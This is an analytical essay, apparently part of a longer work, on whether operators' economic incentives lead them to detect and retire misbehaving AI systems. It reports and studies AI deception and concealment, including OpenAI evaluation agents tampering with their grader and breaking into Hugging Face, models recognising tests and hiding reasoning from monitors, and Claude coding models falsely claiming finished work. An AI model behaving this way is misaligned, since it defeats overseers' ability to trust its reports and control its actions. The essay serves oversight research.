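A rough calculation suggests that owners were under little pressure to remove idle servers. If one useful server in ten falls out of use each year, owners replace every machine they remove with a useful one, and the idle share stays at 30%, then 7% of the fleet falls idle each year. Owners must remove the same number, or 23% of the idle machines, so an idle server runs for more than four years on average before it is removed. The one-in-ten figure is a guess. Doubling it would halve the time to about two years, which is still long for a machine with no function.

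Much of this computing has since moved to rented cloud servers, where the waste appears on a monthly bill. In a 2025 survey by Flexera, which sells software for controlling such bills, companies still estimated that they wasted 27% of their cloud spending.

Public agencies have abandoned many automated systems, sometimes only after outside pressure. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 that government bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused. Agencies often acted because they doubted the systems worked, but legal challenges, critical press coverage and civil society campaigns also played a large part. The study included only systems that had been stopped, so it can't show what share of systems survive.

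Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows how long it can take to stop a failing system. From 2015 the government calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's annual income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people whose fortnightly earnings varied. Those who received the false demands knew at once that something was wrong, but the department had counted the debts as savings. The government kept using the method until late 2019, although tribunal rulings from 2017 onwards had found it unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$721 million, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

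Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, offered hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Wong and colleagues (2021, *JAMA Internal Medicine*) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The tool missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. It scored 0.63 on a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from others, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83.

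Hospitals did not drop the tool en masse. In 2022 Epic released a revised version that hospitals were to train on their own patients' data, another case of repairing a system and continuing to use it. The original had already been in use for years before the Michigan test. The same medical centre had nonetheless switched the tool off in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the alerts multiplied. I think the alerts prompted a shutdown when low accuracy had not because low accuracy is hard to see on a ward. A nurse who sees one false alarm can't tell whether the tool is wrong a tenth of the time or most of the time. A flood of alerts interrupts everybody at once, and the staff it interrupted worked for the organisation that could turn the tool off.

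### Why operators wait

Several of these companies treated token counts as a measure of benefit when they measured cost, so waste looked like success. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Robodebt had the same problem, since each false debt improved its figures. Choosing a better measure is hard. Uber's chief operating officer said in May that he could not link AI use to, say, 25% more useful features for customers. An operator in his position has little idea what its AI is worth, even though it knows exactly what the AI costs.

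Other systems keep running because nobody is responsible for them. This probably explains most of the idle servers, where the person who ordered the machine has left and the person who pays for its electricity doesn't know what it does. The same thing is starting to happen with AI agents. According to PPC Land, the software company Dataiku claims that an audit at one client found more than 400 agents, when the client's chief information officer had expected about 40. In KPMG's survey, only 35% of leaders said that the cost of running their AI was fully visible and actively monitored, and 13% said they learned the cost only from the bill.

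Shopify seems to have dealt with both problems early. It renamed its ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering asks the heaviest spenders what they are doing. It also automatically cuts off access for an employee whose spending jumps within a day, who can renew it if the jump was deliberate. Gergely reports that this cutoff has caught runaway agents and exposed faults in Shopify's systems. The cutoff works because a runaway agent's spending changes suddenly, so it would miss an agent that had wasted the same modest amount every day since it was installed.

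The sunk-cost fallacy, continuing with something because one has already paid for it, is a plausible third cause, but there is little evidence of it in AI. Staw (1976) gave business students the role of an executive who funds one of two company divisions. Those who had chosen a division themselves, and then learned that it had done badly, put more money into it than those who had inherited the choice from someone else. A manager who championed an AI project may well behave the same way. However, companies mostly rent AI by the token, so they have less money tied up in any one model than they did in the servers they used to buy. They still can't recover the work of fitting the system into their other software, or perhaps the reputation of whoever proposed it. Patience can also be mistaken for sunk-cost reasoning, since a company that expects better models next year may have good reason to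 keep an unprofitable project alive.

Pressure from above is much better documented. Three-quarters of the organisations in KPMG's survey said their chief executive owned AI as a strategic priority, and 79% of the leaders said AI would remain a top investment priority even in a recession. A junior manager who wants to stop a useless agent in such a company has to contradict the chief executive. Executives can also have their own reasons to want high usage. Roytburg points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which all had employees chasing token counts, were heavily invested in the technology they were encouraging people to use. A rise in the value of Anthropic had accounted for nearly half of Amazon's recent profits. Executives may therefore have seen less waste in the high usage than engineers did.

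### How fast and how strong

Operators corrected the waste within months, and sometimes within weeks, when a large bill reached someone who had to explain it. Uber used up a year's budget in four months and imposed limits no more than about two months later. That is quick for a large organisation, and much quicker than the years that idle servers and Robodebt lasted. Publicity helped at Meta and Amazon, and an operator whose waste isn't publicised might take longer.

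The pressure to cut waste grows with the money at stake, so it is strong at only a few companies. A company with 1,000 employees that spends $15 a month on AI for each of them has an annual bill of $180,000. If a quarter of that is waste, the company loses $45,000 a year, which is probably less than it would cost to employ someone to find it. A quarter of Meta's 30-day consumption would be worth about $30 million at June prices. The heaviest users are therefore the most likely to look for waste, and they also have the most agents to check.

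Even there, the pressure changed how companies used AI much more than which AI systems they kept. Employees made the wasteful requests and the models followed them, so there was no reason to retire the models. Where companies did change models, they usually moved simple tasks to a cheaper one. Uber says it chooses models by cost and "intelligence". As with the solvent company's rival agent, a switch can therefore lower the bill without revealing anything about the new model's other behavior.

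## Misbehaviour that operators do not see

Anyone who opened the right log could have found the idle servers and the pointless prompts. A system that behaves well where the operator looks and differently elsewhere is harder to deal with. A system can do this without planning to. For example, a coding model might learn in training to write careful code where an automatic test will run on it and careless code everywhere else, without having any view about its operator. The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that language models deceive in any richer sense than this, but whether or not he is right, an operator trying to weed out bad systems has much the same problem.

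### What a screening test leaves behind

Suppose operators run 1,000 AI systems, of which 800 are aligned, 100 misbehave openly, and 100 misbehave but conceal it. The operators test every system and shut down those that fail. This removes 90% of the systems that misbehave openly, only 5% of those that conceal it, and, by mistake, 5% of the aligned ones.

| | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
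|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 800 | 760 | 722 |
| Misbehaving openly | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Concealing | 100 | 95 | about 90 |
| Misaligned share | 20% | 12.1% | 11.2% |

One round of testing cuts the misaligned share from 20% to about 12%. A second round barely helps, because nine in ten of the remaining misaligned systems are concealing. The test can't distinguish these from aligned systems, so each round removes 5% of both groups and the ratio between them stays at 100 to 800. Further rounds therefore never push the misaligned share below 11.1%.

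An operator who counts incidents will think the screening went better than it did, because open misbehaviour has fallen by 90% while the number of misaligned systems has fallen by a little less than half. If a particular system passes the test, the chance that it misbehaves openly drops from 10% to about 1%, but the chance that it is concealing something rises from 10% to 11%.

The result depends mostly on how much more often the test removes concealing systems than aligned ones. If it removed 20% of the concealing systems in each round instead of 5%, ten rounds would cut their share to about 2%, but operators would also shut down 40% of their aligned systems. So repeated screening works even with a fairly weak test, as long as the test can detect concealment to some degree. Much of the disagreement about the first premise is over whether operators have such a test, and whether they will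 still have one when the systems are more capable.

### How hard to punish

In the screening example every system keeps its character, and the operators only choose which to keep. Lo and Zhao, whose wider model concerns AI systems that depend on humans to restore them after failures, also ask which kinds of system spread when humans penalise the ones they judge to be self-directed, meaning that they use their resources to replicate themselves instead of helping people. The penalty π is the fraction of its copies that a system loses when evaluators judge it to be self-directed. It runs from 0 to 1, and evaluators misjudge a system with probability ε. The model has four types, each with its own growth rate relative to a system that pays no costs and suffers no penalty:

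- An openly self-directed system grows at 1 − (1 − ε)π, because it suffers the penalty unless the evaluators make a mistake.
- A compliant system grows at (1 − c)(1 − επ). It pays a cost c for doing what humans want, and evaluators sometimes penalise it by mistake.
- A displaying system grows at 1 − c_D. It remains self-directed but pays c_D to look aligned, and evaluators never penalise it.
- An escaping system grows at 1 − c_E, where c_E is the cost of replicating outside the channels that humans control.

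Lo and Zhao work through an example in which c and ε are both 0.10, c_D is 0.15 and c_E is 0.20. The table gives the growth rates under their three penalties and, in the last row, under the largest possible penalty.

| Penalty | Openly self-directed | Compliant | Displaying | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |
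| 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.810 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Compliance outgrows open self-direction when 0.9(1 − 0.1π) > 1 − 0.9π, which requires a penalty π above about 0.123. It outgrows display only when 0.9(1 − 0.1π) > 0.85, which requires a penalty below about 0.556. Systems that actually help people therefore spread when the penalty is between these limits, while a higher penalty favours systems that only appear to help.

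The economic reply relies on shutdown as its remedy, and shutting a system down completely corresponds to a penalty of 1. With these numbers, that remedy favours display, because evaluators wrongly condemn 10% of compliant systems and never condemn a displaying one. Harsher punishment therefore mostly hurts the honest systems.

More accurate evaluation solves the problem. If evaluators made mistakes 5% of the time instead of 10%, compliance would be the better choice at every penalty above about 0.11, including complete shutdown. If they made mistakes more than about 27% of the time, no penalty would make compliance the better choice.

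The worrying result depends heavily on the assumption that evaluators never catch a displaying system. If they caught even 5% of these systems, compliance would again be the better strategy at the maximum penalty. The result therefore requires a displaying system to look aligned more reliably than an aligned system does. This is plausible, since students who study only for the exam sometimes outscore students who understand the subject.

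The effect would also be slow. At the maximum penalty, displaying systems gain about 5% on compliant ones in each generation, so if they began as 1% of the population, they would need about 95 generations to become as numerous. Lo and Zhao accept that a rare type with a small advantage can take very long to spread. Once it has spread, though, the problem can appear without any change in the systems, because people see their existing self-directed behaviour when the penalties end.

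### A simulation of testing as selection

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated what happens when test scores decide which AI models get copied. Each model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has a value (how much good or harm it does in the world) and a signal (how good it looks on an alignment test). A belief that does harm but looks good is deceptive. Every test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score is the average signal of the activated beliefs. Models with higher scores leave more copies in the next generation. The true value of their beliefs has no direct effect on copying. Eicher ran each setting about 50 times.

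In the simplest version, the outcome depended on how closely signal and value were correlated. With no correlation, about a quarter of beliefs were deceptive at the start and an average of about 35% at the end, compared with none under perfect correlation. The models' final scores were almost the same in all cases, between about 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not have told a harmful population from a harmless one. Stronger selection mostly got the population to its final state sooner and did little to improve that state.

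Eicher then divided beliefs into three clusters, one good, one roughly neutral, and one harmful but with signals as strong as the good one's. When 10% of beliefs came from the harmful cluster, 31.8% of beliefs were deceptive at the end of the simulation. The real increase is probably smaller than the difference between these figures, because the final count includes any belief that does harm and looks good, and some beliefs from the neutral cluster fit that description. Some of the increase also comes from the way Eicher set up the clusters, since selection on signal was bound to eliminate neutral beliefs and keep harmful ones that scored as well as the good ones.

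The more useful experiments compared remedies. Rewriting the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not significantly change scores and lowered the models' true value. Gradually improving the evaluator, so that signal tracked value more closely, cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered scores, which Eicher calls "economically destructive". Only one scenario reduced deception and raised true value without a detectable loss in scores. It combined both remedies with random changes to the models' beliefs between generations, and cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points.

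The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because no simulated model here detects that it is being tested, and the beliefs in Eicher's simulation are much simpler than anything inside a real system. But in both the simulation and Lo and Zhao's model, stricter selection is a poor substitute for better measurement, which matters for the economic reply.

### Retraining against observed faults

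Retraining, the usual response to a fault, can produce concealment much faster than copying can. Suppose a developer lowers a model's reward whenever an overseer catches it cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating only where the overseer doesn't notice. Both changes earn the same reward because the penalty depends on detection, so training will tend to favour whichever is easier to learn.

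Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, write that, in training generally, models penalised for cheating "sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly rather than stop". Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, so he knows its weaknesses well. But plenty of retraining does what developers want, as it did for the search agent that learned to stop searching when it knew enough.

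*The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to describe how the problem could build up over time. A powerful AI called Alex sometimes works around its developers' controls to get more reward. The developers catch some of this and train against it. Each round leaves a version of Alex that is more patient or harder to catch, until the developers see no misbehaviour, just as they would if the training had worked. In the story they keep going because they want the useful work that Alex does, which is also why real operators prefer retraining to shutdown.

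In the screening example, suppose the operators retrain the 95 misaligned systems they caught instead of shutting them down, and four in five become aligned while one in five learns to conceal its misbehaviour. All 1,000 systems stay in service, of which 876 are aligned, 10 misbehave openly and 114 conceal their misbehaviour. The misaligned share is then 12.4%, compared with 12.1% after shutdowns. Retraining also avoids shutting down the 40 aligned systems that the test wrongly flagged.

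On these assumptions, retraining leaves a smaller share of systems misaligned than shutdown does, as long as fewer than about one in six of the caught systems learn to conceal their misbehaviour. That fraction is very hard to measure, because operators would have to detect the concealment to count it.

### The agents that worked on their grader

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating its models' capabilities with roughly 1,200 AI agents. According to Lo and Zhao, much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the problem they had been given, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

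OpenAI had ample technical skill and owned the agents, the grader and the computers, but Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, as Galetti (2026) recounts in the opinion column *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*. Transformer adds that the unwanted behaviour took at least several days to detect in each of the test incidents that came to light that summer, at OpenAI and elsewhere, and weeks or months in some cases.

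The episode wasted computing power as well as breaching security, because OpenAI was paying to measure how good the agents were, but the agents tried to manipulate the measurement. Worse, an agent that fools its grader gets a high score, so an operator who keeps the best scorers in order to remove bad systems would keep that agent.

People disagree about what the agents' behaviour meant. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition, though it doesn't dispute that they broke instructions and covered up cheating. Christiano and Wiblin think the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents neither saw humans as obstacles to overcome nor tried to take full control. The first premise of the economic reply doesn't depend on who is right, because the operator didn't see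 what the agents were doing in time, whatever was driving them.

After OpenAI learned of the misbehaviour, it said on 18 August that it would slow the development of its models while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). This is decent evidence for the other premises, since a company in fierce competition with its rivals was willing to slow down to deal with misbehaviour it had noticed.

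The behaviour was extreme in scale, but the underlying tendency is common. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found cheating in all its evaluations of what models can do. It treats its figures as lower bounds because the cheating monitor may miss some cases.

### Systems that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Regulators call such software a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, argues that AI systems can acquire one through training, without anyone installing it. Ferrara's definition requires that something in the input distinguishes a test from ordinary use, that the system changes its behaviour in response without disclosing it, and that the change improves its score.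 The definition excludes a chatbot that openly refuses a request because it looks like a test, and one that does worse on unfamiliar material.

Companies can also create the gap themselves. In April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. The version Meta released to the public was different, so an operator who chose Maverick for its ranking got a model that the leaderboard hadn't ranked.

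Models have become much better at recognising tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. It also reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

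How often a model mentions being tested is no longer a good guide to how often it notices. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that UK AISI found Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it had noticed in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

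A model that recognises a test does not necessarily misbehave outside it. Suspicion also helps a model conceal misbehaviour only if the model is less suspicious in ordinary use. If it suspected a test in every conversation, it would have no occasion to behave differently. There is some evidence, however, that models act on their suspicion. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's reasoning about being in an evaluation, and its covert misbehaviour increased. UK AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them.

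Many developers now rely on monitors, usually a second AI that reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning. Monitoring works best if a model has to write its reasoning down. UK AISI tested whether models could solve mathematics problems without doing so, as the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model.

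The institute also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long texts. In a simulated environment, recent models that tried to get past a monitor succeeded much more often than earlier ones. The models were asked to do these things, so the tests don't measure how often models do them unasked. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in most of the runs, even though UK AISI had switched off its safeguards. Even so, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

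### Whether detection keeps up

Operators can also learn to detect hidden misbehaviour. Volkswagen used software to cheat laboratory emissions tests, but a team at West Virginia University measured emissions from cars on the road and found the discrepancy, which prompted enforcement. Developers can similarly compare a system's behaviour in tests and in real use, search old records once they know what to look for, and train better monitors.

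Anthropic's investigation of its own models shows that detection is improving but can still miss incidents. In July 2026 the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a group of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. They contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

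That is a far better search than any company could have done a few years ago, and it is real evidence that such incidents were rare. But it came about seven months after the earliest incident, and Anthropic found the missing transcripts because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider. The scan also looked for a kind of misbehaviour the company already knew about.

In a personal post about UK AISI's earlier work, Jordan Taylor, the lead author of the December report, thinks that for now people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, and can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted in a model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed instances of research sabotage in tests of four advanced models. But Taylor also warns that overseers may be "playing on easy-mode" compared with what's coming.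 Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because a researcher who plants a goal can check whether a detection method found it.

In the screening example, better detection helps only if it widens the gap between how often a test removes systems that conceal misbehaviour and how often it removes aligned ones. If concealment improves as fast as detection, operators put in more effort without getting a better result.

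METR's review of Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside judgment on how well a leading developer can detect faults in its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that was both pervasive and unknown to the company. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, which tests are most likely to miss, it claimed only that the expected harm is low. It also acknowledged that the models may notice evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk from misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven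 months.

In October, METR gave its assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

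The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. An outside reviewer with more access might have found stronger safeguards, or more problems. Still, they based their reassurance on the models' limited capability, which protects people only until the models improve, and developers are spending enormous sums to improve them.

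Most operators know much less about their systems than Anthropic does but, unlike testers, they see what happens in real use. A system that behaves well only in tests will misbehave in front of customers, and if that breaks a product or loses money, its operator will probably find out without much effort. Operators lose this advantage when the harm comes late or falls on someone else. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was the victim.

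An operator has to rely on checking to find harm of that sort, and a clean record can be very weak evidence that there is none. Suppose someone at the solvent company reads 300 of the agent's runs closely and finds nothing wrong. If a close reading always revealed misbehaviour, the company could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 1% of runs. If a close reading reveals concealed misbehaviour only one time in twenty, that limit rises to about 20%.

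## Misbehaving systems that are still worth running

An operator that discovers a system misbehaving may still keep it running, because the system can do valuable work despite its faults and replacing it may lose the operator more than tolerating them. This weakens the economic reply, which relies on operators wanting to stop a misbehaving system because they bear the cost.

### The keep-or-replace rule

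An operator that considers only its own finances will keep a system as long as

V − w − h > V′ − s.

V is the value of the system's output, w is what the system wastes, and h is the harm the operator bears. V′ is the value of the best replacement, net of its own waste and harm, and s is the cost of switching, such as rewriting software and testing the new system. Money already spent on the old system doesn't belong in the calculation, although some operators may count it because of the sunk-cost fallacy.

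Suppose a travel company uses an AI system to advise its customers. Over a year, the system's output is worth $1,000,000 and it wastes $50,000. Its bad advice also does $400,000 of harm, mostly to customers who miss connections or buy the wrong tickets. The company bears a tenth of that through refunds. A harmless replacement would be worth $930,000, and switching would cost $60,000.

| | Value of keeping | Value of switching |
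|---|---|---|
| Company bears a tenth of the harm | $910,000 | $870,000 |
| Company bears all of the harm | $550,000 | $870,000 |

The company keeps the system. This leaves it $40,000 better off than switching would, but leaves its customers $360,000 worse off. If the company had to bear all the harm, it would switch.

The company would switch if it bore more than a fifth of the harm, or if the wasted computing rose by more than $40,000, to above $90,000. The $360,000 of harm to customers is not enough to make it replace the system. The corrections at Uber and Meta are therefore weak evidence about harmful systems, because those companies were paying for all of the waste themselves.

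If the figures are annual and the company pays to switch only once, the replacement is worth $20,000 a year more than the current system and takes three years to repay the switching cost. Few companies plan to use one AI model for that long. A company that expects a better model within a year has good reason to tolerate the current one until then and switch only once.

### Who pays for the harm

The $360,000 is an externality, since it falls on people who had no part in the decision. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who usually defends markets, illustrates the problem with the example of a bakery whose noise bothers its neighbours. The bakery can offer them money or free bread, or the neighbours who mind most can move away. If the bakery pollutes a whole city's air, it can't negotiate with every resident, so a government has to step in. Global pollution is harder to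 deal with because governments have to cooperate. The essay treats the risk of human extinction from AI as an extreme case, because the harm would be global and delayed and people disagree about whether it will happen at all.

The travel company's customers could in principle solve their problem as the bakery's neighbours do. If they paid the company $100,000 to switch, the company would gain $60,000 overall and the customers would gain $260,000. In practice there are thousands of customers, most of whom lost a small amount, and many don't know that the system's advice caused their losses. A commenter on the essay expects a similar problem, finding out which systems are dangerous, to be the main difficulty in bargaining over AI risk.

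Liability, the legal duty to compensate people one has harmed, moves the cost back to the operator. If every injured customer sued and won, the company would bear the full $400,000 and would switch, but if only one in ten did, as in the example, it would bear about a tenth of that and would not switch. Courts could make up for the missing claims with larger awards. Awards of more than twice the harm would make this company switch, and awards of ten times the harm would make it bear the full cost.

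Liability works badly for very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $5 million runs a system that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5,000, or half a percent of it. (Pinter's model of diversion has a similar gap, because no single investor bears the loss to the whole economy.)

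Regulators can act before harm happens. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models with strong cybersecurity skills, but a US government directive on export controls soon forced it to suspend both. Under the rule, this cut V to zero until Anthropic had satisfied the government. *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, about three weeks after its launch. It came back with a new classifier, a program that screens requests. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the trick that had prompted the directive.

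No lawsuit could have produced a result in three weeks. But the government got the system repaired rather than retired, and persistent attackers can still get past a safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI had to decide three times in less than a year whether to keep or replace GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

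OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. But OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

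The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The economic reply fits this case almost perfectly. The rule suggests that this is because the previous week's version was nearly as valuable and switching back cost very little.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold. One wrote that they had "literally lost my only friend overnight". OpenAI made GPT-4o available again within days (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with the chatbot. But 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so even a tenth of 1% would be 700,000 people.

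The restored model was not the April update, but a professor on an OpenAI advisory council still described GPT-4o as very sycophantic. The warmth that worried people was also what its most devoted users were paying for. The rule treats V and h as separate quantities, but this trait raised both, so OpenAI could not easily remove the harm without losing some of the value.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said it did so because it had improved the personality of newer models and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, reported that officials gave another reason in internal meetings, which was that they had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain. By then a California judge had consolidated thirteen lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by ChatGPT, according to Keegan's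 *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy*.

These explanations are compatible. To Vima notes that 0.1% of users could be hundreds of thousands of people, and that only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could select the model. If 300,000 such users had all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $6 million a month, which is small for a company of its size. So V had fallen while h had risen, and either change would have pushed OpenAI towards retiring the model. The public evidence doesn't show which mattered more.

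Even after that, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still build products on it through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to end that access on 14 January 2027, eleven months after the model left ChatGPT. OpenAI gave developers three months' notice, although it normally promises six for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires less. A special concern about GPT-4o is unlikely to explain the short notice, because OpenAI set the same date for GPT-4.1.

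Some users may have suffered serious harm between August and February. In October 2026 the parents of a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged her to stop taking her medication and to hide this from her doctors. She died in February, a day before OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help.

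A safer replacement existed while GPT-4o was still available. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, researchers in New York and London found in April 2026 that GPT-4o tended to support users' delusions, including when users asked about giving up psychiatric medication. They found that GPT-5.2 broke off such conversations and advised users to seek help. If the allegations in the lawsuit are true, GPT-4o's remaining users bore most of the harm from keeping it available.

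OpenAI is now bearing some of this cost. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against the company, and private plaintiffs filed others the same week (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). OpenAI disputes responsibility. In an earlier case over a teenager's suicide, it attributed the death at least partly to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The states sued eight months after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT, so these suits could have influenced the retirement only if OpenAI expected them. They may well affect how it handles the next model that users become too attached to.

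### Coding models that oversell their work

Operators sometimes benefit from running a misbehaving system even when they bear nearly all the harm themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described such a case in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), his account of working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He reported that the models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, played down problems, and sometimes cheated on hard tasks without making this clear.

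In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running its tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but never connected them to the rest of the program. The program still used the old code, so the existing tests passed. In its report, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

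Greenblatt kept using the models but added safeguards, including a checklist to complete before stopping, a program that kept a model running until it declared the checklist complete, and separate AI reviewers. Opus 4.5 sometimes falsely declared the checklist complete, and the reviewers sometimes accepted misleading reports. The final setup mostly solved the problem of unfinished work, but it made the work slower and more bloated.

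Greenblatt's experience is probably worse than most people's because he gives the models unusually hard tasks and lets them run for long periods without supervision. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary coding with a person closely involved. He doubts that the models have coherent hidden goals, and guesses instead that training rewarded them for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade.

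Overselling can also lead an operator to misapply the rule, because it has to estimate V from what it sees. Suppose the travel company's system produces work that looks worth $1,000,000 but is really worth $900,000. The company thinks it gets $910,000 by keeping the system but really gets $810,000, so it turns down a replacement that would be worth $870,000 after the cost of switching. It loses $60,000 a year without knowing it.

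Operators have a strong incentive to fix this, since they are paying for unfinished work. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour he described will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and about a 45% chance that it will be almost completely gone. Overall, he thinks commercial incentives "don't solve the problem but might help a bunch". He expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about whether the work is good. Safety research contains many such tasks, so the worst of the remaining problem could fall there.

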